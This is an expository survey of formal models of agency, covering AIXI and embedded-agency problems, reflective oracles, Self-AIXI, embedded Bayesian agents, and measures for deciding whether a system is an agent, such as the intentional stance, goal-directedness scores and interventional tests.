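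a_k = argmax over a_k of Σ … max over a_m of Σ (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The sums before the rewards are over the possible percepts at each step from k to the last step m. The final sum is over every program q that produces the whole sequence of percepts, past and future, when given the actions. AIXI keeps the programs that fit what it has seen and gives shorter ones more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step. Unlike an agent in a POMDP, AIXI doesn't need a modeller to list the states of the world, because each program supplies its own states.

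Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to be simulating them. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program could approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the right value. Finding AIXI's best action is harder because it requires comparing totals over all these programs, and when two actions are nearly equal, rising estimates may never show which is better. AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any environment it considers, and none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains a working AIXI.

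This breaks realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Some guarantees hold without it. If a program starts with a weight of 1/1,024, AIXI assigns the percepts it receives at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the program assigns them, so in the long run it predicts about as well as any program could. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that other guarantees fail. Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds never settle, and the agent will at times be almost certain of one false hypothesis and later of the other. The existing proofs that AIXI or its variants act well, rather than just predict well, all assume realizability.

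### Four problems for an agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant use the term "embedded agency" for being an agent that is part of its environment. Such an agent is smaller than its world, is made of the same kind of parts, and has no fixed channel through which all its interactions with the world must pass. Demski and Garrabrant divide the difficulties into four overlapping problems.

One problem in decision theory is how an agent can compare its actions when it can predict which one it will take. Suppose it can take a $5 note or a $10 note and knows that it will take the $10. To value taking the $5 in the usual way, it needs the probability of each result given that it takes the $5. It calculates this by dividing the probability of taking the $5 and getting that result by the probability of taking the $5. Both are zero, so the value of taking the $5 is undefined.

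An agent that uses logic instead of probabilities can do worse. A program might choose between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One proof that would make it take the $5 is a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Taking the $5 makes this statement true, because in logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, and the program doesn't take the $10. So the program can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any statement with this property is itself provable. A program that searches for long enough will therefore find the proof and take the $5.

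Giving an agent a little uncertainty about its own action does not necessarily solve this. Suppose it nearly always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It can then assign a value to turning right, but that value is very low because the agent expects its circuits to be damaged if it does so. If that is the only reason it turns left, its reasoning has gone wrong. People take the $10 without difficulty, and Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody has yet explained how.

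The problem of embedded world-models is how a small agent can represent a large world that includes the agent's own model. One example is a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and then build the road somewhere else, so any map the mapmaker draws will be wrong.

Robust delegation is the problem of trusting a later or more capable agent. A person planning a drive through a new city chooses the route but leaves the individual turns of the wheel to their future self. This is hard for formal agents. If an agent trusts its future self because it trusts all its own reasoning, Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. If it trusts its future self without a reason, it can fall into the procrastination paradox, where it puts off an important task every day because it expects to do it the next day, and never does it.

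The last problem, subsystem alignment, is that the agent's parts may work against one another. An agent that builds houses might create a part whose only goal is to build stairs, and that part could fill the house with stairs.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions in the same way as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result Joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses covers the whole history of actions and percepts, and an action changes the weights of the hypotheses just as a percept does. Suppose two equally probable hypotheses remain. In one, it is about to rain and the agent takes an umbrella with probability 0.9. In the other, it will stay dry and that probability is 0.1. If Joint AIXI takes the umbrella, its probability of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.9. AIXI's probability of rain would stay at 0.5,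 because its hypotheses don't predict actions. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of evidential decision theory.

Researchers had usually assumed that this design fails, but nobody had analysed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter test it in one of the simplest possible environments, where the reward equals the action the agent has just chosen, 0 or 1. One of AIXI's hypotheses is exactly this rule, so the probability AIXI gives to the whole sequence of rewards never falls below that hypothesis's starting weight. Joint AIXI has no such hypothesis, because each of its hypotheses must also predict the actions and loses weight when it predicts them badly.

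Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can stop Joint AIXI from learning, by adapting a theorem about binary sequences in which every second digit repeats the one before it. For some sequence of actions, the probability that the agent gives to the rewards it receives shrinks towards zero, so it never learns to expect each reward to copy the action. No program could generate this sequence, which looks as if an adversary had chosen it to confuse the agent.

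Some of the programs behind Joint AIXI's predictions stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Normalisation corrects this by dividing each probability by the total. Suppose the agent gives 0.60 to the correct reward, 0.01 to the wrong one, and the remaining 0.39 to neither. Dividing by the total of 0.61 raises the probability of the correct reward to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with normalisation, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Together, the two theorems show that the original agent learns that the correct reward is far more likely than the wrong one, but keeps giving too much probability to the possibility that no percept will follow.

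They think the result probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, though this is an open question. A larger gap is that a real Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the confusing sequence. Nobody has proved whether it learns to act well in reasonable environments when it chooses its own actions. The positive theorem also covers only predictions about actions the agent takes, and an agent that predicts these perfectly can still be wrong about the alternatives.

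Wyeth and Hutter briefly describe a variant that reweights its hypotheses only by how well they predicted the percepts, given the actions. This variant gives every percept sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability AIXI gives it, so the copying environment can't defeat it in the same way.

### Oracles that answer at random

Joint AIXI still isn't one of its own hypotheses, because it is harder to compute than they are. Adding more powerful programs to the hypotheses doesn't solve this, since the agent that reasons about them becomes more powerful too. The difficulty also arises when two agents try to predict each other. In the game of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code, they can't both predict correctly, because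 the loser would then have chosen the other side. If each runs the other's program to see what it will do, neither ever finishes.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this with an oracle, an imaginary device that any program may consult. A program can ask the oracle whether another program, which may consult the same oracle, returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes (1) if the probability is greater than p and no (0) if it is less, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

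Consider a program M that queries the oracle on whether M returns 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite, returning 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A fixed answer is always wrong, because M never returns 1 if the oracle always answers yes, and always returns 1 if the oracle always answers no. Suppose instead that the oracle answers yes with probability x, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is greater than one half, 1 − x is less than one half, so the oracle should always have answered no. If x is less than one half, it should always have answered yes. The only consistent value is x = 1/2, since M then returns 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for every such question at once.

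An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. If their utilities are u(0) and u(1), both between 0 and 1, it writes a program that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

and takes action 1 if the oracle says that this is more than one half. Suppose action 0 is taking the $10, with a utility of 1, and action 1 is taking the $5, with a utility of 0.5. The probability is then 0.25, so the oracle says no and the agent takes the $10. It avoids the false proof about the $10, but only because Fallenstein and colleagues assume that it already has a program for what each action would cause. The oracle therefore makes self-prediction consistent without explaining where an agent's beliefs about its alternatives come from.

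When several such agents play a game, they always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, each agent shows heads half the time, using randomness from the oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents reach.

Besides consistent answers, agents that learn about one another need beliefs that give some probability to the strategies the others really follow, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. A simple example uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players repeat the game forever and consider only strategies that cooperate until a certain round or until somebody defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for good. The best reply to any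 beliefs about these strategies is also a strategy of this kind, so each player can give some probability to the strategy the other really follows. But the players have to know the game in advance, and the set of strategies is tiny.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to construct a much larger set of strategies. It contains every strategy that a program can compute and the best strategies for agents with beliefs about the whole set. Bayesian players in a known, repeated game then come close to a Nash equilibrium. In an unknown game, players also come close to one if they explore more by sometimes picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it for a while.

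These agents, including a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, therefore satisfy realizability by design. They also need less computing power than AIXI seems to. For some reflective oracles, a program can produce estimates that converge on the right answers, though nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach for this reason, but they note that it still assumes unlimited computation. An agent with unlimited time has no use for a faster processor, so it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat a chance to improve itself.

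Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players consult the same oracle. They think the assumption makes more sense for one agent that uses a single oracle to predict both itself and its world.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every future step. People are often less sure of themselves when they plan. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It learns to predict its own actions from its past ones. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then act as it predicts.

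Suppose an agent can enrol in a course for a fee of 3. If it later studies, it gets a reward worth 10, and otherwise it gets nothing. AIXI values enrolling at 10 − 3 = 7, because it assumes it will study. If Self-AIXI thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it will study, it values enrolling at 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1 and doesn't enrol. If it had enrolled, it would have seen that studying was the better choice and studied, so its prediction was too pessimistic. But because it doesn't enrol, it gets no direct evidence of this.

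Catt and colleagues present a proof that Self-AIXI's behaviour nevertheless converges to AIXI's, but Wyeth and colleagues find gaps in it. The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's policy is among the policies it considers, which is realizability applied to the self. Catt and colleagues don't construct a set of policies for which this is true, but Wyeth and colleagues do, using reflective oracles. The proof also depends on a technical condition about what the agent would do in situations its policy doesn't lead to, and nobody has shown that any set of policies and environments satisfies it.

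Self-AIXI avoids searching through future plans, much as game-playing programs save time by learning to imitate the moves that a long search would find. It still needs unlimited computation because it averages over a universal range of hypotheses. It also treats its own policy and its environment as independent, so it can't use what it learns about itself to predict other agents it may meet.

### Agents that learn about others from themselves

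*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption of independence. Its embedded Bayesian agents form hypotheses about whole "universes", each containing the agent, its environment and any other agents. Like Joint AIXI, they predict their actions and percepts together, and they treat their own choices as evidence about agents that resemble them.

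Suppose two agents play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r. It cooperates if r is above 5/7, or about 0.71. With an exact copy, r is 1. In standard game theory, the rational choice is to defect whatever r is, because neither player's choice causes the other's.

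Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that prefers simple hypotheses will expect such similarities. Describing a universe that contains two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits, whereas describing a universe that contains two specific, unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. They prove that an agent that gives simpler universes more weight always starts out treating its own policy as informative about its environment.

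Such agents may still not cooperate. A universe with any one unrelated program is much less probable than a universe with a copy of the agent, but there are about 2^1000 programs of that length, so together the universes with unrelated programs can easily be as probable as the one with the copy. The theorem guarantees some connection between the agent and others, but cooperation in the example requires a connection strong enough to make r greater than 5/7. Whether r is that high depends on what the agent observes.

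They also prove that embedded Bayesian agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium" if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, but those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent has stopped taking. As in the cosmic-ray problem, an agent that always defects because it expects a disaster if it cooperates could be in such an equilibrium.

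Meulemans and colleagues assume realizability in the first part of their work. In the second, they ensure it with reflective oracles and a set of hypotheses that includes every computable universe. The resulting agents can predict one another without an infinite regress, but only because they have the same unlimited computing power as reflective AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that these agents are still a useful model of AI systems built on networks that predict both what the systems will observe and what they will do.

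### An agent made of its world's own bits

All the agents so far have a decision procedure that the world can't interrupt. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) remove this protection. They first let the agent and the environment share storage, so that the environment can change the agent's memory and program. They then let the environment carry out all the agent's computations. In the most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that runs the universe. The agent thinks only as fast as the universe processes those bits, and it ceases to exist if the universe overwrites them.

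Orseau and Ring measure intelligence in this setting by asking, in effect, which bits a designer should put on the tape. Demski and Garrabrant object that this designer is superintelligent and looks at the world from outside. The agent is therefore now part of the world, but its designer is separate from it, as AIXI was.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to include every problem of embedded agency, but it "makes so few assumptions" that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. This criticism seems fair if the theory is meant to explain how an intelligent agent thinks. The measure can rank one string of bits above another, but it doesn't show whether the better string plans, follows habits or is a huge table of instructions. The criticism is less damaging if the aim is only to do what AIXI's framework can't, which is to define success for an agent that its world can slow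 down, alter or destroy.

An agent in this position also has to treat its future self as part of the environment. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found that naive versions of such an agent can fall into the procrastination paradox, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2014).

### A world bigger than any agent

The repairs based on oracles put the agent in its world by giving it unlimited computation. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the agent's limits. It concerns the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is so much bigger than the agent that the agent can't learn a final best policy and does better to keep adapting. Earlier work usually imposed a limit on the agent's memory or computation by hand, but in this paper's model the limit comes from the agent being inside the world.

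They assume a world that can run any program and that follows the same local rule everywhere. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black or white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and the colours of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell two steps ahead instead of one increases the number of surrounding cells one must know from eight to 24.

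An agent is then a finite region of the grid that works as a small machine, with sets of inputs, outputs and internal states, one rule for updating the internal state and another for producing an output. If the outside world affects the internal state only through the inputs, the rest of the world is a POMDP from the agent's point of view. A POMDP usually starts with a boundary between agent and environment, but here the boundary is a fact about how part of the world works, and the modeller has to find a region that meets the condition.

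An agent whose memory takes up ten cells has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 internal states, so it can't produce some patterns of behaviour. A larger memory has more states, but the grid is infinite and always larger than the agent, so the agent can't count on realizability. Lewandowski and colleagues ask how well it adapts rather than whether it finds the truth.

Their measure, interactivity, uses the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence, written K:

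interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

Behaviour here includes both inputs and outputs. The table gives some invented values in bits.

| Future behaviour | K alone | K given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one action | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Complex, but builds on the past | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's maximum interactivity depends on its capacity. They propose, as a philosophical thesis, that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting.

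No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity (K) in general, so interactivity is measured with prediction errors instead. The agent predicts its future behaviour twice, once with a predictor that keeps learning and once with a copy that has stopped learning. Its interactivity is the amount by which the continued learning reduces the squared errors. To score well, the agent has to keep doing things that it can't predict yet but can learn to predict.

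They also prove that an agent that maximises this score does worse if it stops learning. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a predictor that has stopped learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy, so its score is zero. The proof shows that endless learning helps an agent maximise interactivity, but not that it would help an agent with some other goal, such as keeping a lawn green.

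In the experiments, the agent observed only its own previous actions, so its whole task was to predict itself. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network for choosing actions. Deep linear networks, whose layers only add up weighted inputs, kept their interactivity high with actions that rose and fell in a slowly changing wave. Networks that also set negative values to zero between layers, as most modern networks do in some form, soon produced actions with no predictable pattern, and their interactivity collapsed. Making the linear networks wider helped a little, and making them deeper helped a lot.

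The predictor was linear in both cases, which may have favoured the linear networks, because it could probably learn their actions more easily. The programs also didn't run inside a simulated world like the Game of Life, and nothing in their surroundings could damage or rewrite them. The experiments therefore provide evidence about which networks can keep learning from their own behaviour, but don't test whether an agent could discover that it is part of its world.

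## Deciding whether something is an agent at all

All the models described so far take the agent as given. Even when the agent is only a region of cells in the Game of Life, the modeller has to choose the region. Nobody thinks a stone rolling downhill is an agent, but people disagree about thermostats, bacteria and chess programs. A model of agency would be more useful if it could also show which things are agents.

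### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people can explain the same thing from different "stances". In the physical stance, they predict what it will do from its materials and the laws of physics. In the design stance, they assume it will work as its designer intended. In the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. Dennett considered the intentional stance justified whenever it helps people predict what the thing will do.

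McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, put part of this idea into mathematics. They consider a system that receives a sensor reading and produces an action at each step. To interpret it as an agent, an observer imagines an environment that responds to these actions with new readings and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system may never see. McGregor and colleagues call such an environment, together with its goal, a teleo-environment. A teleo-environment ε fits a system with policy π if no other policy π′ would be more likely to succeed at least once:

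P(success | π, ε) ≥ P(success | π′, ε), for every π′

The environment represents what the observer takes the system to believe, so it needn't resemble the system's real surroundings. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on when it reads "cold" and off when it reads "warm". All of these interpretations fit it:

| The world the thermostat "believes" it is in | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| A room with a working heater | Someone looks in at a random moment and finds the room comfortable |
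| A quiz in which "on" is the right answer to "cold" and "off" to "warm" | Ten right answers in a row |
| A game that ends for good if the thermostat ever breaks its own rule | A prize that arrives at a random moment during the game |
| A world in which its actions have no effect | A coin lands heads |

Changing the ten right answers to eleven, twelve and so on produces endlessly many more.

The last interpretation fits anything, including a stone. The third is more interesting because it makes following the rule the single best policy. An observer can construct such a game for any deterministic policy. A random policy is never the single best one unless memory is limited, so McGregor and colleagues conclude that, without memory limits, a policy is the single best one under some interpretation exactly when it is deterministic. The fact that a policy is the best way to achieve something therefore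 doesn't show that whatever follows it is an agent. They admit that their framework can't yet rank interpretations, although they doubt that anyone would find the third kind useful.

The beliefs an observer attributes to a system also depend on the goal. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once, and its first attempt works 90 per cent of the time, but the system can't see the result. Action A would bring a second success if the first attempt worked, and action B would bring a first success if it failed. The system should choose B, because A works only if the system has already succeeded. An observer might then think the system is certain that it failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule, as long as each update also assumes that the system hasn't yet succeeded. This way of updating can fail for systems with limited memory,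 such as the absent-minded driver.

### A goal and its opposite

Even if the observer knows the true environment, the goal remains uncertain. The proof takes one line. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of every policy's value:

V_π(−R) = −V_π(R)

The best policy for a reward function R is the worst policy for −R. For example, a person who drinks tea every morning may like tea and choose well, or may hate it and always choose what they like least.

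Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalize the argument. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer who knows the whole policy π has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Any reward function fits, because one possible planner produces π whatever the rewards are. Watching the person longer doesn't help, since the observer already knows everything the person would do.

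The earlier procedure for extracting a world model from a policy avoided this problem by assuming the agent was competent at pursuing known goals. Armstrong and Mindermann think an observer always needs some such assumption, which they call normative. They compare this to David Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about what others want, so they presumably share such assumptions, for example that people tend to choose what they like.

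### Choosing the simplest description

One way to choose between interpretations is to prefer simple ones. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device description is a rule that gives an output for each input, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. Starting with even odds, they use Bayes' rule:

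P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. AlphaGo's policy network is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of all the network's weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because the agent and device descriptions are about equally simple.

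Orseau and colleagues' experiments use a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each move a device makes depends on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent heads for one of the four balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The odds in the table follow from Orseau and colleagues' reported probabilities.

| Observed path | Better description | Approximate odds |
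|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | hundreds of millions to one |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 900 to one |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | agent | 100,000 to one |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to one |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the direct trip to the magenta one because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. A path that heads for one balloon and then another also counts as an agent's path, but only if the model allows agents to change goals.

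The result for random movement is misleading because the test compares only two descriptions. Picking one of the four directions at random for each of the 100 moves would predict the path slightly better than either. The test also classifies a system that follows walls as a device. A goal of avoiding walls might describe that system well, but the only goals the test included were the four balloons.

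The general version of the test replaces these short lists with all possible programs, weighted by length as in AIXI. A device program can then contain a small planner that works out what an agent would do, so the agent description can never be shorter than the device description by more than the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. Everything may then look like an agent, so they propose an extra penalty for complicated goals. In close cases, the verdict depends on how large the modeller makes the goal penalty.

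Simplicity doesn't solve the problem of opposite goals either. Reversing both the rewards and the planner takes only a few extra bits, so "likes tea and chooses well" and "hates tea and chooses badly" are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that, in any reasonable programming language, some of the simplest descriptions are useless, such as one in which a person wants nothing and just happens to follow the policy. They argue less formally that a sensible description of a person is much longer, because it would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

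### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, stay closer to Dennett and measure how much a goal helps to predict behaviour. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese on the left or the right, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1. To allow for agents of different competence, they predict each action with a probability proportional to

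exp(β × the action's expected utility)

When β is 0, the prediction is a random guess, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. The measure uses the β that best predicts the mouse's behaviour, here ln 2, which gives the correct probability of 0.8. The average log probability assigned to the mouse's action is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

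The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, because a longer task gives an agent more opportunity to show what it is pursuing. Ten such choices could yield a score of 6.9, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, nor should it, since a utility function has no fixed unit.

Reversing the sign of the utilities doesn't change the score either. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19 for wanting it, because a negative β predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score. That would make the measure match ordinary speech, but only by stipulating that a mouse which regularly avoids cheese doesn't want it.

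Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the measure fails when the goal is out of reach. If there is no cheese, every policy is equally good at getting it, so they say that every mouse counts as fully directed at it. But every mouse then scores 0, which is the right result if the score measures evidence, because nothing the mouse does could show whether it wants cheese. The same reply works for their mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it turns. Their examples do show that a low score can't distinguish having no goal from having no way to pursue it.

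A harder problem is determining how specific a goal is. If the only yellow things in a mouse's world are pieces of cheese, wanting cheese and wanting something yellow predict the same behaviour and receive the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would accept a different piece of cheese, or whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only later. One could find out by changing the mouse's world.

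### Changing the world to see what responds

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly may be the best possible way to stop the water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change its size if the pipe were wider.

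In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chooses, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. The experimenter can change how the world works and give the mouse time to learn about the change.

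| Chance of reaching the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | right |

If the mouse's habits change in this way, its choice counts as a decision. Another experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so it cares about its position only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, experiments of this kind can identify which variables are decisions and which are goals.

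A summary by the same researchers, also called *Discovering Agents*, applies the method to a common type of learning program, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor chooses actions using those estimates. A modeller who doesn't treat the actor as an agent would wrongly conclude that the program isn't trying to influence its reward. The experiments instead identify both parts as agents that together influence the reward.

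The three tests disagree about some simple cases:

| System | Simplicity | Predictive gain | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that exactly blocks a pipe | probably a device, since "it stays put" is a short description | maximum score, if the model lists other sizes as options | not an agent |
| Thermostat that always responds correctly | borderline | maximum score | not an agent by itself |
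| Mouse that always runs from cheese | unclear, because a single left-or-right rule is already short | maximum score for wanting cheese | an agent |

The rock gets a high predictive score because the measure depends only on what a system does, not why. Interventions correct this mistake, but they don't solve the problem of opposite goals. A mouse that always chose the worse side would also change sides whenever the experimenter moved the cheese, so the experiments show that cheese matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse wants more or less of it.

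If somebody rewired a thermostat's heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training of a reinforcement-learning program as an agent, but usually not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts. They think this helps explain where simple agents get their goals. That is plausible for thermostats, but by the same reasoning a rock together with the plumber who chose it is also an agent.

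### Is agency relative, like velocity?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) concludes from such cases that something is an agent only relative to a frame of reference. The paper says an agent needs four properties, based largely on earlier work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argues that each depends on an arbitrary choice.

| Property | What somebody has to choose first |
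|---|---|
| It is an individual, separate from its surroundings | where to draw the boundary |
| It is the source of its own actions | which causal variables to include |
| It has goals or norms | what makes a goal meaningful |
| It adapts its behaviour to pursue them | which changes count as adapting |

Abel and colleagues show that an agent's boundary can be drawn in different places with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, in which the stick can count as part of the person or part of the world. This is true but proves little, because moving the boundary changes which thing we are asking about. A man's weight also depends on whether we include his coat, but that doesn't make weight arbitrary. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that their argument also rests on the other three properties.

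To show that the source of an action is relative, they rely on Kenton and colleagues, who accept that whether something is a decision depends on the variables in the model. A model that left out the location of the cheese couldn't show that the mouse responds to it. But this is a reason to include more variables. It doesn't show that a model in which the mouse is an agent and one in which it isn't are equally correct. Supporting the premise would take cases where two good sets of variables give different answers, and the thermostat may be one if the second set includes its designers.

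The premise about goals is the strongest, since every system's behaviour is consistent with many goals and something else has to select among them. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has exactly that goal, or that a rock wants to convince everybody that it is a rock. But that doesn't mean the choice is arbitrary. Attributing a goal to the mouse helps us predict where it will go when the cheese moves, whereas attributing one to the rock adds nothing to what we can predict from physics. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for choosing a frame.

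The premise about adapting seems to rest on mistaking ambiguity for relativity. A fixed rule that gives a different action for each input is adaptive in the sense that its outputs vary, but not in the sense that the rule itself changes. Once we separate these two properties, responding and learning, as Carnap separated two meanings of "confirm", each question has a definite answer. However, a reader commenting on the summary of *Discovering Agents* points out that people can change their whole policy after a single event, so an experimenter can't always tell a new policy from a new response under the old one.

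Even if the argument shows that agency is relative, that doesn't make agency unreal. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both speeds are facts, and neither is more correct. Similarly, it can be true both that a thermostat isn't an agent and that the thermostat and its designers together are one.

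Physics also has a rule for converting one velocity into the other, and some facts, such as whether the passenger reaches the dining car, are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined frames mathematically or proved their claim, so their theory has no comparable rule. But some facts about agents also seem to be the same in every frame. The mouse, for example, changes sides when the cheese moves, whether or not anyone calls it an agent. If agency consists of facts like this, then the frame mainly affects how we use the word "agency".

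### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. They add that the standard models treat an agent's surroundings as fixed. But when two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

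Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't solve the problem, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and they conclude that the weights don't encode goals directly. But a network's weights determine what it does, so if the two tasks lead to different behaviour, the difference must be somewhere in the weights, and the experiment shows only that these classifiers couldn't find it.

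Some goals may also depend on things outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a therapist who tells a client that she is really looking for recognition. The client could be pursuing recognition without representing it as her goal.

These are good reasons not to conclude from a score of 0.19 that the mouse has an inner desire for cheese. But anyone who uses the same utility function and the same record of the mouse's behaviour will get 0.19, so the fit between a model and a system is an objective fact. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to run simulations and watch for signs such as persistence, though somebody would still have to decide what a system must persist in doing.

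### The missing model of an agent

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan argue that part of the difficulty comes from reinforcement learning itself, which has a standard model of an environment, the MDP, but none of an agent. A particular learning algorithm can't serve as that model, because it is only one example of how an agent might work. They want researchers to look for a general model and for any laws that govern all agents. If agency is frame-dependent, as Abel later argued, such a model would have to include the frame.

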